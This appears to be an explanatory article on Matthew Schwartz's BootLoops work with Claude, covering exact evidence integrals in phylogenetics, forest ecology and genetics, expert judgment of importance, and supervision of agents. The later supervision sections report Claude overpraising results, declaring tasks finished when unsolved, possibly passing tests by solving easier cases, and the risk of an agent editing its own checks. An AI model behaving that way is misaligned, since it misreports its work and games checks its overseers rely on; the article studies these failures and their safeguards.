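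Z(h + 1, t) / Z(h, t) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

This is the rule that reduced the areas under xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ to a single simple one. Statisticians know it as Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability that the next toss will be heads. After eight heads in ten tosses, it gives 9/12, or 3/4. The rule also gives the evidence, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor for each toss. The factors for the eight heads are 1/2, 2/3 and so on up to 8/9, and their product is 1/9. The factors for the two tails are 1/10 and 2/11, which bring the evidence to 1/495.

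Evidence integrals are in one respect much easier than Feynman integrals. Their exponents are counts, which are never negative, so a program can multiply everything out and integrate term by term. Feynman integrals usually have polynomials in the denominator, and physicists work in slightly more or fewer than four dimensions to control infinities, which makes some exponents fractional. These complications produce the polylogarithms and elliptic functions. An evidence integral with a uniform prior and polynomials whose coefficients are fractions is also a fraction, though its numerator and denominator are often enormous.

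### A family tree for four species

Schwartz's main example comes from phylogenetics, the study of how species descend from common ancestors. The data are DNA sequences from several living species, aligned so that each column shows the base (A, C, G or T) each species has at one position. Ignoring where the root lies, there are three possible trees for human, chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan, depending on which of the other three species is paired with the human. The remaining two species form the second pair. Each tree has five branches, one leading to each species and one joining the two pairs. The tree is the hypothesis, and its branch lengths are the unknown parameters.

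The simplest model of DNA change, named after Jukes and Cantor, treats all substitutions of one base for another as equally likely. If t is the expected number of substitutions per position along a branch, let

x = e^(−4t/3)

so that x is 1 for a branch of zero length and approaches 0 for a very long one. The base at the far end of the branch is the same as at the start with probability (1 + 3x)/4, and it is any particular different base with probability (1 − x)/4.

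Take a column in which human and chimpanzee have G while gorilla and orangutan have C. Nobody knows which bases the ancestors at the two forks had, so the calculation adds up all 16 possibilities. For the tree that pairs human with chimpanzee, the probability of the column is

f = (1/256) × [1 + 3x₁x₂ + 3x₃x₄ + 9x₁x₂x₃x₄ − x₅(x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄) − 2x₅(x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄) − 4x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅]

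Here x₁ to x₄ belong to the branches leading to human, chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan, and x₅ belongs to the middle branch. If every branch has zero length, each x is 1 and f is 0, as it should be, because the species have had no time to diverge.

Schwartz chose a prior that makes every x uniform between 0 and 1. Each x then averages 1/2, so x₁x₂ contributes 1/4, x₁x₃x₅ contributes 1/8, and so on. The terms in the brackets sum to 31/16, and dividing by 256 gives an evidence of 31/4096. The same calculation gives 11/4096 for each of the other two trees, where this column requires at least two substitutions instead of one. The column is therefore about 2.8 times as probable if human and chimpanzee form a pair.

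The same method works for longer alignments, but a program must multiply the polynomials for all the columns before integrating, because the columns share the same five branch lengths. The Jukes–Cantor model depends only on which species agree, so GGCC and AATT have the same polynomial. With four species there are 15 such patterns, so an alignment of any length reduces to 15 counts, which become the exponents of the polynomials. In the expanded product, a variable raised to the power m integrates to 1/(m + 1), so the evidence is a sum of fractions and therefore an exact fraction.

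### Finding the fraction from remainders

An alignment of 1,000 columns can produce about 10¹⁵ combinations of powers, since each of the five exponents can run from 0 to 1,000. The final fraction's denominator could have about 4,600 digits. Calculating with such fractions directly would be slow, so the programs use remainders and reconstruct the fraction at the end.

The number of columns limits how large the denominator can be, and for the single column 4,096 is enough. The evidence is a probability, so the numerator must lie between 0 and 4,096. A program first does the whole calculation modulo 13, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13. Fractions work in this arithmetic too, since dividing by 4 becomes multiplying by 10, because 4 × 10 = 40 leaves a remainder of 1. This calculation gives a remainder of 5 for the numerator. Repeating it with 17 and 19 gives remainders of 14 and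 12. Since 13 × 17 × 19 = 4,199 is greater than 4,096, only one number in the range has all three remainders, and it is 31.

The programs use primes about as large as a processor can handle in one step. About 240 primes of 19 digits each are enough to align 1,000 columns. Schwartz requires that a second reconstruction from different primes give the same fraction. He also compares the result with a high-precision numerical calculation of the original integral.

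The second set of primes would show whether the reconstruction had used too few primes, and the numerical integral would show a mistake in multiplying out or adding the terms. Both checks start from the same polynomials and counts, so neither would show whether Claude had misread the alignment or derived the wrong polynomial. A simpler test might catch a wrong polynomial, since the evidences for all 256 possible single columns must add up to exactly 1.

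The methods for Feynman integrals also provide a shortcut between datasets. As with the coin, rules connect the evidence for one set of counts to the evidence for another, though for four species each step involves several integrals at once. Annihilator, the program behind the Watson proof, finds these rules without modification, with changes in the pattern counts replacing changes in the propagator powers.

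Exact fractions also reveal exact ties. The two less likely trees in the example tie at 11/4096, because swapping gorilla and orangutan turns one tree into the other and leaves GGCC unchanged. A sampling program would return two slightly different numbers. Longer runs would bring them closer together, but neither sampling nor ball arithmetic can show that the true difference is zero. Someone who notices the symmetry can prove the tie without calculating anything, but in a large dataset the identical fractions may be the first sign of the symmetry.

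### When an estimate is good enough

Phylogeneticists have estimated these evidences by Monte Carlo for about thirty years. Plain sampling from the prior works badly because most choices of branch lengths make the observed DNA extremely improbable, and a random sample rarely includes the few that contribute most. Better methods approach those values gradually. Stepping-stone sampling, for example, increases the weight given to the data in stages and multiplies the ratios between stages. Paul Lewis, who co-wrote the 2011 paper on stepping-stone sampling, also worked with Schwartz on the exact method.

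An estimate is good enough for many questions. *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure* uses the natural logarithm of the evidence to compare several models of how proteins are related. The model with a common ancestor scores −7,646 with a standard error of 20, and the model with independent ancestors scores −8,164 with a standard error of 14. An error of 20 in the logarithm is a factor of almost 500 million in the evidence. But the gap between the two models is 518, about 21 times the combined standard error, so exact values would not change which model ranks higher.

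Exact values could change a conclusion if the gap were much smaller. Suppose the true logarithms differ by 3, which is a Bayes factor of about 20, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. The estimates would put the models in the wrong order about one time in seven. A longer run would make this less likely. If the true difference were only 0.5, exact values would give the correct order, but the Bayes factor would be 1.6 and few people would base a conclusion on it.

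Schwartz also notes that a sampler may pass the usual tests and still miss a separate region of good parameter values. Its error bar would then be too small, and a longer run might not help. Biologists could find out how often this happens by checking samplers against exact values from small trees. The BootLoops paper explains the method but gives no example of an exact evidence value overturning a published estimate.

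The evidence depends on the prior even when it is calculated exactly. Schwartz's prior implies an average branch length of 0.75 substitutions per position. If the average is 0.1 instead, the evidence for the GGCC column is still an exact fraction, but the Bayes factor in favour of pairing human with chimpanzee rises from 2.8 to about 16, because the same change is much less likely to happen twice on short branches.

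The choice of hypotheses can matter as much. In a lecture, Lewis (2026) gives the example of a polytomy, where several lineages split at the same point. The usual analysis gives no prior probability to trees with polytomies, so if the true tree has one, every tree it considers is wrong. He compares this to tossing a fair coin when the only hypotheses are a bias towards heads and a bias towards tails. With eight heads in ten tosses, and a uniform prior within each hypothesis, the exact evidence favours a bias towards heads by about 30 to 1. Yet a fair coin gives a split at least this uneven 11% of the time.

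More tosses don't solve the problem, because a fair coin gives one of the two wrong hypotheses a probability above 95% about one time in ten, however long the run. More digits can't address the cause either, but Lewis describes a prior that does, by also allowing polytomies.

### More species and richer models

The exact method works only for very small trees, while many phylogenetic studies involve dozens or hundreds of species. A tree for n species has 2n − 3 branches, so the integral has five variables for four species, seven for five and 17 for ten. The number of possible trees grows faster, from three for four species to 15 for five and 2,027,025 for ten. Schwartz says the evidence is an exact fraction for four and five species under the simplest models, but his package for these calculations, JaCK & Jill, handles only four.

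The method also needs a simple model of how DNA changes. JaCK & Jill gives exact fractions for the Jukes–Cantor model and for Kimura's models, which allow some kinds of substitution to be more common than others. If the model is more general, or if some positions change faster than others, the package uses ball arithmetic to give a range that provably contains the evidence. If the ranges for two trees overlap, it reports the comparison as inconclusive. The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of different rates in the model.

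A biologist with real data may have to choose between an exact answer from a crude model and an estimate from a more realistic one. When positions in the DNA evolve at very different rates, the error from ignoring those differences can easily be larger than the sampling error, and the estimate is then the better choice.

### Other fields and earlier work

The same form appears in the statistics of mixtures, where the question is whether data come from one population or several. Schwartz applies it to disputed authorship. Suppose one author writes a share s of a text and uses the word "upon" with frequency p, while a second author writes the rest and uses it with frequency q. The chance that a randomly chosen word is "upon" is

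sp + (1 − s)q

which is a polynomial in the three unknowns. The word counts become exponents, and each proposed division of the text among authors has an evidence that a program can calculate exactly. His companion paper covers the Federalist Papers, Shakespeare and the Bible.

Some other matches from the search are less close. The forest and genetics projects also start from counts, but the forest calculation relies on a recurrence in the numbers of trees of each species. For bursts of gene activity in single cells, Schwartz has to settle for ball arithmetic, because the likelihood is a product of hundreds of factors whose rounding errors build up.

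Mathematicians and statisticians had already done much of the groundwork. Gel'fand, Kapranov and Zelevinsky studied a general class of integrals in 1990 that includes both Feynman integrals and these evidences. Algebraic statisticians had written models of family trees as polynomials by 2005. In 2009 Lin, Sturmfels and Xu showed how to calculate the evidence exactly for small mixture models, and BootLoops uses their method in Mixalot, its program for mixtures. The exact method for mixtures therefore came from statistics, and Claude turned it into a working program. For family trees, Claude brought in more from physics, mainly the rules that connect one set of counts to another and the programs that find those rules.

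## Finding out whether a correct result matters

When Claude claimed a fantastic result in particle physics, Schwartz could judge it himself, and according to Zinner it often wasn't fantastic. In other fields he couldn't tell, and DeepTech describes him nodding along because he had no grounds for objecting. So he consulted specialists. In almost every project outside physics, they told him that the mathematics was sound but people in the field wouldn't find the result very interesting.

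In March, Schwartz had called domain expertise essential for judging Claude's accuracy. By October, programs did much of that checking, and he needed experts to judge whether a correct result mattered. A correctness check can't test this, because it compares an answer only with the quantity it should equal. Whether the answer matters depends on what people in the field already believe and what they would do differently once they knew it.

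Suppose an exact calculation gives a Bayes factor of 1,000 against some theory. A biologist who had given the theory a 50% chance would now give it about one in a thousand, and might drop a research programme. A colleague who had already put it at 1% would, given the same result, lower that to about one in 100,000 and carry on as before.

### A forest run as a lottery

Ecologists usually explain the variety of trees in a tropical forest by differences between species, such as tolerance of shade or fast growth in gaps. Neutral theory leaves out all such differences. Hubbell published his first simulations of this kind in 1979. He recalls in *Revisiting Hubbell 1997*, on Reflections on Papers Past, that the theory was complete only when he added immigration and the formation of new species, and that hardly anyone cited the 1997 paper until his book came out in 2001.

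In the theory, a plot holds a fixed number of trees, J. Whenever one dies, a new tree takes its place. Its seed comes from the surrounding region with probability m, and otherwise its parent is a random tree in the plot. The parameter θ describes the region's diversity and rises with the region's size and the rate at which new species form.

Rampal Etienne's 2005 formula gives the probability of a particular census under these rules. For two trees, it is simple. Each tree descends from some immigrant that founded its family in the plot. If I = m(J − 1)/(1 − m), the two trees have different founders with probability I/(I + 1), and two founders belong to different species with probability θ/(θ + 1). The chance that the trees are of different species is therefore

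I/(I + 1) × θ/(θ + 1)

A full census is harder because nobody knows how many founders each species had. Ten trees of one species could descend from one to ten founders, so ten species with ten trees each allow ten billion combinations. Etienne showed that a program doesn't need to list them. The rest of the formula depends only on the total number of founders, so the program can add the species one at a time and keep a running table of totals. But for a plot with about 21,000 trees, some entries in that table have thousands of digits, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic can't hold a number above about 10³⁰⁸.

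DeepTech says that in twenty years nobody had solved the equation on large real datasets. That is an overstatement if it includes single censuses, because Etienne published a program with his formula, and ecologists have used it on the larger trees of Barro Colorado Island in Panama, the same forest Claude analysed. Including all the saplings, or several censuses at once, would take much more computation. In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz claims only that the probability obeys an exact recurrence and that ecologists usually approximate it by Monte Carlo.

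Ecologists have repeatedly counted the trees in a 50-hectare plot on the island since the early 1980s. Claude's calculation, applied to these data, indicated that the mix of species changes 4.5 times faster than neutral theory allows.

A single census can't show this, because it contains no clock. The limit comes from the turnover of trees. Suppose the plot has 21,000 trees and 2% die each year, so that 2,100 are replaced in five years. A species with 1,000 trees makes up a fraction p = 1/21 of the plot. Ignoring immigration, each replacement adds one tree to the species with probability p(1 − p) and removes one with the same probability. The gains and losses mostly cancel, and the typical net change after 2,100 replacements is

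√(2 × 2,100 × p(1 − p)) ≈ 14 trees

If a drought kills a third of that species, the losses no longer cancel, and the change is far outside what the lottery allows.

Neither Zinner nor DeepTech specifies which measure of change the figure of 4.5 refers to. If it refers to the size of a typical change, the species in this example would typically gain or lose about 62 trees instead of 14. If it refers to the variance, which is the square of that size, the typical change would be about 29 trees.

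### What ecologists already knew

Schwartz was excited and took the result to James O'Dwyer, a professor of plant biology and an expert on neutral theory. O'Dwyer admired the technical achievement but said it would likely "be met with a shrug by many ecologists", because they already knew that real forests change too fast for the theory.

The literature supports him. In 2014 Ryan Chisholm and colleagues analysed changes in the abundance of more than 4,000 tree species in 12 forests. They found large fluctuations, which fitted models where conditions favour different species at different times. A year later Michael Kalyuzhny, Ronen Kadmon and Nadav Shnerb added such changing conditions to neutral theory and applied it to Barro Colorado Island. Their version was much better than the original at explaining the short-term fluctuations and how quickly the forest's composition drifts from its starting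 point. In 2016 Tak Fung and colleagues, including O'Dwyer, wrote that purely neutral models closely fit the abundances in a census but substantially underestimate how much those abundances fluctuate over time.

Ecologists had published the main finding about ten years earlier, using data from the same plot. An exact calculation could still sharpen the comparison by making the neutral prediction more precise, but it can't reduce the uncertainty in the observed rate. That rate comes from one forest over a few decades, including a severe drought in 1983.

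O'Dwyer suggested also using the calculation to subtract what neutral theory predicts and study what is left. He had thought about the theory this way for years. A 2016 University of Illinois news item describes a paper he co-wrote comparing neutral theory to the ideal gas law. That law works well for most gases, but more specific laws are needed at low temperatures or high pressures. Ecologists might similarly need to adapt neutral theory to particular systems.

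How much of the change is left after subtracting the effect of chance births and deaths depends on what the 4.5 measures. If the causes of change are independent, their variances add. In that case, if the 4.5 is a ratio of variances, chance births and deaths account for 1/4.5 of the variance, or 22%, and other causes for 78%. If it is a ratio of typical changes, chance births and deaths account for only 1/4.5², or 5%. Either way, most of the change has some other cause, such as weather, competition or differences between species.

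To describe the rest, O'Dwyer, Schwartz and Claude built a minimal model of the trees' life histories, meaning how fast each species grows, reproduces and dies. This too continued O'Dwyer's earlier work. According to the University of Illinois' *New model can accurately predict a forest's future* (2025), he and his graduate student Kenneth Jops had published a model in 2023 that combines such life histories with a census to calculate each species' effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would fluctuate by chance as much as the real one does. If only a few of a species' thousand trees produce surviving offspring, its numbers fluctuate like those of a much smaller population. Jops and O'Dwyer found that species with similar effective sizes were more likely to keep coexisting. The university also publicised a 2025 paper in *Science* that linked genetic data to the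 dynamics of a temperate mountain forest.

DeepTech reports that the new model closely matches the Panama data and that the team is trying to extend it to other forests. The extension is the more important test, because the team built the model knowing how the Panama forest had changed. The other forests can serve as held-out points if the team settles the model's form before looking at their data.

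### From rare mutations to pairs of mutations

The genetics project began with a formula from 1992, which Stanley Sawyer and Daniel Hartl derived to describe how natural selection affects the frequency of mutations. Take a sample of n copies of a chromosome and count how many mutations appear on exactly i of them. Without selection, the expected number is M/i, where M depends on the mutation rate and the size of the population, so twice as many mutations appear once as appear twice. Harmful mutations seldom become common, so selection pushes the counts towards the rare end. With selection of strength S, negative for harmful mutations, the expected number is

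M ∫ C(n, i) xⁱ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ⁱ × (1 − e^(−S(1−x))) / [(1 − e^(−S)) x(1 − x)] dx

where x is the mutation's frequency in the whole population, which runs from 0 to 1, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies from n.

Schwartz says floating-point programs fail on this integral when selection is strong and the sample is large. Claude computed it exactly and applied it to gnomAD, the largest public database of human genetic variation, using the protein-coding DNA of about 730,000 people. That is 1.46 million copies of most chromosomes, so the largest values of C(n, i) have about 440,000 digits.

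Claude was very enthusiastic about the results. Schwartz was unsure, so he wrote to three biologists for their opinions and eventually brought in Michael Desai, a colleague at Harvard. Desai also approved of the mathematics but thought the original question had limited scientific value. DeepTech doesn't report his reasons. One may be that the 1992 formula, even when solved exactly, assumes a constant population size. The human population has grown enormously, and that growth also produces many rare mutations.

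The first calculation still has a modest use. Geneticists estimate the effects of mutations with programs such as polyDFE, dadi and fastDFE, which work in floating-point arithmetic. Schwartz proposes using the exact values to find where those programs stop being reliable. He and Desai have written a companion paper on the solution.

Desai suggested studying pairs of nearby mutations on the same chromosome instead. If one mutation is on 10% of the copies of the chromosome and another is on 20%, they would occur together on 2% if they were unrelated. If they occur together on 8%, they are associated, usually because they have been inherited together. In a 2018 preprint, Desai, Daniel Rice and John Novembre had used the joint frequencies of nearby mutations to test the standard model of ancestry, in which every pair of lineages is equally likely to meet in a common ancestor as one goes back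 in time.

Two processes break up such pairs when the body makes eggs or sperm. In crossing over, the two copies of a chromosome, one from each parent, swap everything beyond a certain point. This separates two mutations if the point falls between them, which is very unlikely when they are close together. In gene conversion, a short stretch of one copy, often a few hundred bases long, overwrites the matching stretch of the other. This separates the mutations if the stretch covers only one of them.

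Rough figures for humans show when this matters. Crossing over happens about 1.2 times per hundred million bases in each generation. Suppose copied stretches are 300 bases long and each base has a six-in-a-million chance per generation of lying in one.

| Distance between mutations | Chance of separation by crossing over | Chance of separation by gene conversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 bases | 1.2 in a million | 4 in a million |
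| 100,000 bases | 1,200 in a million | 12 in a million |

When two sites are 100 bases apart, gene conversion is more than three times as important as crossing over. Over 10,000 generations, crossing over alone would weaken the association between them by about 1%, and both processes together by about 5%. A geneticist who ignores gene conversion will therefore expect close pairs to be more strongly associated than they are. For sites 100,000 bases apart, gene conversion hardly matters.

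Claude analysed 5.7 billion pairs of mutations in the genomes of 113 Gambians from the 1000 Genomes Project. According to DeepTech, it also used inequality certificates, which come from computer-assisted proof. A certificate rewrites an expression to make a bound on it easy to see. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it can never fall below 1. Claude found that gene conversion explained about 95% of the total discrepancy between the mutation pairs and the standard model.

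### How new is the genetic result?

DeepTech says the finding matters because nearly all classic analyses of linked mutations, from reconstructing ancient populations to locating disease genes, leave out gene conversion. Many standard methods do leave it out, but geneticists have long known about the problem. In 2001, two groups, led by Kristin Ardlie and Linda Frisse, found weaker associations between close sites in human DNA than crossing over predicts, and both proposed gene conversion as an explanation. Richard Hudson's widely used 2002 simulation program has an option to include it. In 2015, Amy Williams and colleagues measured it directly by comparing parents with their children, which produced the six-in-a-million figure above.

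If the 95% holds up, the new findings would be the size of the effect across the genome and precisely how much it distorts the standard model. People who build methods for reconstructing population history could use these findings to decide which correction to make first.

Exact arithmetic can establish what a model with gene conversion predicts, but other processes can leave similar traces. The same mutation can arise twice on different copies of a chromosome, which also creates new combinations, and a single copying error can change several neighbouring bases at once, which strengthens the association between close pairs of mutations. Sequencing often doesn't show which of a person's two copies carries a given mutation, so programs infer it statistically, and a wrong inference can also look like gene conversion.

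The number of pairs also overstates the amount of evidence. All 5.7 billion come from 226 copies of each chromosome. If the sample has 20 million variable positions, each position belongs to 570 pairs on average, so the pairs are far from independent.

The families Williams studied offer a good outside check. If Claude's model requires a gene-conversion rate close to the measured one, the explanation becomes much more credible. A rate ten times higher would suggest that the model is attributing some other effect to gene conversion. Repeating the analysis on a different population would also help. Schwartz is still checking both projects, and the BootLoops paper gives no numerical results for either.

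### When to ask an expert, and what to ask

O'Dwyer and Desai changed more than the wording of the conclusions:

| | Forest | Genetics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's first question | Does neutral theory fit this forest? | How does selection shape rare mutations? |
| Question after the expert's advice | What drives the change that neutral theory leaves unexplained? | Why do pairs of nearby mutations depart from the standard model of ancestry? |
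| Model | Life histories added to chance | Gene conversion added to ancestry |
| Data | Same plot, with other forests to follow | 113 whole genomes instead of coding DNA from 730,000 people |
| Use for the first calculation | A baseline to subtract | Reference values for testing other programs |

The new question in genetics needed a sample more than 6,000 times smaller. Claude had started from a formula and looked for the biggest dataset that fitted it. gnomAD mainly publishes totals for each mutation, which are ideal for measuring how common mutations are but give little help in working out which ones share a chromosome. Desai's question required individual genomes, so data from a hundred people was more useful than gnomAD's totals from 730,000.

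Both experts came in after Claude had finished a calculation. A finished result helps show a busy specialist that the method works, and O'Dwyer might have had less to say about an untested proposal. But waiting for one means doing the first calculation before anyone knows whether it is worth doing. Asking after a small trial run, when there is already a rough answer, puts less work at risk. If a rough ratio of "between three and six" had not interested O'Dwyer, a more precise one would not have helped.

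Asking an expert "Is this right?" invites them to check the mathematics, which programs can do better. It would be more useful to ask what people in the field expected the answer to be, and what they would do differently if it were twice or half as large. In the forest project, ecologists would have drawn the same conclusion from a ratio of 2 or 9. In both cases, the most productive question seems to have been what else the expert would do with the method, since O'Dwyer's and Desai's answers led to the new projects.

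Schwartz has joked that in the forest project he was reduced to a "Claude operator" who translated Claude's formulas for O'Dwyer. The joke shows where the scientific direction came from, but it understates his role. He also had to recognize that Claude's excitement didn't prove the result mattered, and find someone who could judge whether it did.

An expert's judgment has its own bias. O'Dwyer steered one project towards life histories, and Desai steered another towards pairs of mutations, subjects each had already studied. They knew from experience where research on those subjects was stuck, but a different ecologist or geneticist might have chosen another direction. Both also became collaborators, so they now have a stake in the redirected projects. A specialist with no part in the work could say whether the new question matters to anyone else.

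### Could Claude judge importance itself?

Claude's praise is a poor guide to whether a result matters. Suppose one result in ten is important, and that Claude praises all the important ones and 90% of the rest. A result it praises then has an 11% chance of being important, up from 10%. These rates are invented, but Schwartz's experience in physics, where he could check the praise, suggests that Claude praises far too much.

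Part of O'Dwyer's advice, though, was already in the literature. The studies from 2014 to 2016 state in their abstracts that forests fluctuate more than neutral theory predicts, or that the theory needs changing conditions to explain them. A model that can search the literature could have found these studies if someone had told it to look for earlier evidence of the same conclusion before treating the result as important. The search could have shown why O'Dwyer was unimpressed, but it would not have produced his suggestion. In genetics, a search for what the 1992 formula leaves out would quickly have found population growth.

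Predicting what scientists will find interesting is harder. Frontier's *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026) summarises a study by Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn, who used a language model and a map of concepts from 58 million papers to generate research ideas tailored to individual scientists. More than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,400 of these ideas and found about a quarter interesting. In their 2024 preprint, Gu and Krenn also had language models rank the ideas, and the rankings predicted the scientists' ratings better than chance, so a model could help sort a list like Schwartz's 400 candidates. But the group leaders were rating proposals, which can be interesting even if the result changes nobody's mind. Today's models are also much stronger than those of 2024.

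A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Before an expert sees a finished calculation, Claude would write down whether people in the field already know the answer, whether they would care, and what they should study instead. Specialists from outside the project would then judge the same points without seeing Claude's answers. Simple agreement would be a misleading score, because if experts find nine out of ten first results uninteresting, a program that always answers "uninteresting" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything about the field. The test would have to measure whether Claude identifies the interesting results, and whether the specialists would rather work on its alternative questions than on the original ones.

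## Supervising the work and catching Claude's mistakes

O'Dwyer and Desai could redirect a project, but someone still had to supervise Claude's calculations between those conversations. Schwartz could no longer do this as he had in December, when he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising a single paper. At that rate, 36 manuscripts would have taken 1,800 to 2,160 hours, or between 138 and 166 of the 168 hours in each week for three months. His collaborators could do some of the supervision, but several had joined as experts on forests or genomes, not to check algebra.

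### The working set-up

Schwartz ran the projects in separate Claude Code sessions. Agents did the calculations and saved intermediate results in files, "with a human setting the targets and the standards", as Schwartz puts it in the BootLoops paper. A target is something to compute, such as a particular integral, and a standard is the test the result must pass, such as thirty matching digits at points that Claude hasn't used.

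As in December, the files let a new session continue where an old one ended or crashed. A person or another program can also open a file and test its contents. Separate sessions make notation from one project less likely to end up in another.

If an agent saves a wrong value to a file, or writes "verified" beside a value it never tested, an agent in a later session may build on that value without rechecking the calculation.

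BootLoops is also meant for people who don't fully understand how its programs work. They can still set a target and run the final test, but they probably won't notice if Claude picks an unsuitable program.

### How the toolkit grew

A problem that suits Claude may stop suiting it partway through, when the calculation needs an operation that no program provides. Claude could then do the algebra in its own text, as it did for much of the December project. To keep the numbers coming from programs, the BootLoops instruction files require the model to look for an existing tool first, then try to extend one, and write and test a new one only if neither works.

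DeepTech counts more than fifty tools on the BootLoops website. Schwartz says that the Feynman integrals alone required about a hundred new programs and that tools entered the collection in four ways.

Some are translations of useful public packages that physicists wrote for Mathematica, a commercial system. These packages contain the physics code but rely on Mathematica for general tasks such as linear algebra and high-precision arithmetic. Claude wrote open replacements for those general routines from published algorithms, then translated the physics code to use them. SOFIA, which finds where an integral can be singular, now runs this way. No required step needs a Mathematica licence any more, and a model can inspect and change every layer of the code.

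Other programs reached their limits partway through a problem, and Claude upgraded them. The program for auxiliary-mass flow solves a differential equation with several families of solutions. At very high precision, it had to distinguish families that were almost identical, so Claude rebuilt that part of the solver. The changes are in a separate copy, so the original is unchanged and its authors can choose to adopt the improvements.

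Claude also turned methods that existed only in papers into working code. One of these programs, Eichler, evaluates a type of integral that appears in elliptic Feynman integrals. Claude wrote it for a single function, then extended it to a family of elliptic curves and later to K3 surfaces and Calabi–Yau varieties.

Claude built a tool from scratch when no suitable one existed, as it did for the step from an integral's singularities to a list of unknown coefficients.

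### Annihilator in three fields

Annihilator, the program that found the differential equation for the Watson integral, shows why a tool built for one field can work in another. It takes the coefficients of a series and searches for a rule that generates them.

A small example is a walker on a line who steps left or right at random. The number of routes that bring the walker back to the start after 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps is 1, 2, 6, 20 and 70. Call these c₀ to c₄, and suppose that neighbouring numbers obey a rule of the form

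(n + q) cₙ₊₁ = (rn + s) cₙ

The first four numbers give three equations, whose only solution is q = 1, r = 4 and s = 2. The rule then predicts that 4c₄ = 14 × 20, so c₄ = 70, which is right. It also correctly predicts the next number, 252. These matches don't prove the rule, but a short calculation with factorials does.

The same numbers appear in particle physics. The simplest banana diagram has two lines of equal mass m. Physicists often study these diagrams first in two space-time dimensions. If both internal particles have exactly their proper mass, what remains of the integral there is proportional to

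1/√(s(s − 4m²))

where s is the square of the energy. Expanding this in powers of m²/s gives the coefficients 1, 2, 6, 20, 70 again. A program that sees only the coefficients doesn't need to know whether they came from a walker or a diagram.

Claude wrote Annihilator for banana diagrams, most of which have longer rules than this one. The same program then found the rules for family trees and the order-five equation for a walker on a three-dimensional grid.

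Each new field brings more known answers to test Annihilator against, but a fault in it could now affect results in all three fields. Telling the model to extend old tools before writing new ones also makes more and more results depend on the same code. BootLoops includes deliberate duplicates for some steps. For example, Leviathan computes an integral's singularities a second time by an independent method.

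### When Claude says it has finished

Even with these tools, Schwartz found that Claude sometimes declared a task finished when its central problem was still unsolved. A progress report can hide this, because the easy parts of a task usually outnumber the hard ones. The diagram for producing two W bosons reduces to 76 master integrals, 23 of them new. If Claude reported that 53 of the 76 were done, the task would seem 70% complete, but all 23 new integrals, which are the research part of the task, could still be unsolved.

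The remedy is to define "finished" before the work starts, as a test a program can run. A script that computes the whole diagram can't return thirty correct digits if essential pieces are missing. If Claude says the formula is ready, the supervisor can run the script to check.

Claude could still pass the test by solving an easier problem. Suppose the target is a formula for any three masses, but Claude finds one that works only when they are equal. If Claude also chooses the held-out points, and picks only points where the three masses are equal, the formula will pass. The supervisor therefore has to set the range of the test as well as the number of digits.

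This failure also occurs outside physics. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Lynch (2026), a software developer, recalls that the first coding agent he used, in February 2025, often declared tasks finished when the work had barely begun. He mostly blames the software around the model, called the harness, which he thinks has improved much less than the models. If he is right, a harness that doesn't mark a task as done until its test passes would help even without a better model. But he is describing his own experience and didn't compare harnesses under controlled conditions.

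### How long will it take?

Claude also misjudged how long work would take. The supervisor may start a calculation that occupies a computer for weeks because Claude's estimate was too low, or abandon one that would have finished within hours because the estimate was too high. Nobody will discover the error if the calculation is abandoned.

It is better to time a calculation at a few small sizes than to ask how long a large one will take. Suppose a program takes 1 second for a problem of size 10, 8 seconds for size 20 and 64 seconds for size 40. Each doubling multiplies the time by eight, so a problem of size 1,000 would take about a million seconds, or eleven and a half days. Someone who timed only the smallest case and assumed that time grows in proportion to size would expect 100 seconds.

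BootLoops automates a forecast of this kind for the reduction to master integrals, which can involve millions of integrals. Before a reduction runs, a program called Seedling predicts how much memory it will need. If the family of integrals is too large to reduce as a whole, another program, Winnow, can extract the differential equation for just one part of it.

It is harder to estimate how long Claude will need to invent a routine, because there is no smaller version to time. A supervisor can set a time limit, after which the agent has to stop and show what it has produced. This caps the time lost if the estimate is wrong.

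### Long calculations that need a new tool

The third failure Schwartz reports is that Claude would keep working through a long calculation when it should have built a new tool. This mistake can be hard to spot because the program is running, the method is valid, and it may eventually produce the answer.

Ball arithmetic gave a hugely exaggerated bound for the coin with 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, and this example shows how much computation a tool can save. One way to tighten the bound is to cut the range for the probability of heads into smaller pieces. A program needs roughly 2,000 pieces to bring the exaggeration in each down to about 1%, which a computer can handle easily. But a model with three such parameters needs 2,000³ pieces, or eight billion, and a model with four needs 16 trillion.

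Claude wrote ERAS, a Taylor-form routine, when the linguistic data caused the same difficulty, and it avoids most of this work. An agent that kept cutting the range would have been using a correct method and could have reported steady progress throughout.

The supervisor doesn't have to know a better method to notice that a run has taken far longer than forecast, or that each improvement takes much more work than the last. They can then ask Claude whether another field has a way around the problem, which its broad knowledge helps it answer. Some calculations do need weeks, though, and a new program takes time to write and test, so a sensible compromise is to let the long run continue while a second agent looks for an alternative.

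### The working rules

BootLoops comes with written protocols for scientific practice and for working with agents. Under one of them, the model tests a method on data with planted answers before using it on real data. A small planted case can also provide the first timing for a forecast.

Another recommended protocol is to record the source and precision of every reference value, the trusted number against which a program tests a result. The toy integral from earlier has the value ln(3/2) at s = 2. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives this as 0.4054651081081644, while the true value begins 0.40546510810816438197. If an agent saves the shorter number without noting its precision, and a later program pads it with zeros to thirty digits, the correct formula will fail the acceptance test and Claude may start changing it.

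Not recording the source of a reference value can do more harm. If the value came from the candidate formula itself, the two will agree to any number of digits, and the test won't show whether the formula is correct. A record of which program produced the value, and from what input, would reveal this circularity.

According to Schwartz, BootLoops also has two programs, Gatekeeper and Trust, that check the precision and origin of reference values. A program that halts the work is harder to ignore than written rules, which helped only a little in December. But an agent that can change every layer of the toolkit may also be able to change the checks, by accident or to get past an obstacle. The supervisor can guard against this by running the final test from a clean copy that the agent can't edit.

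### Failures that a good problem doesn't prevent

Choosing a suitable problem largely prevents one kind of failure from December, the invented coefficient, because programs produce the digits.

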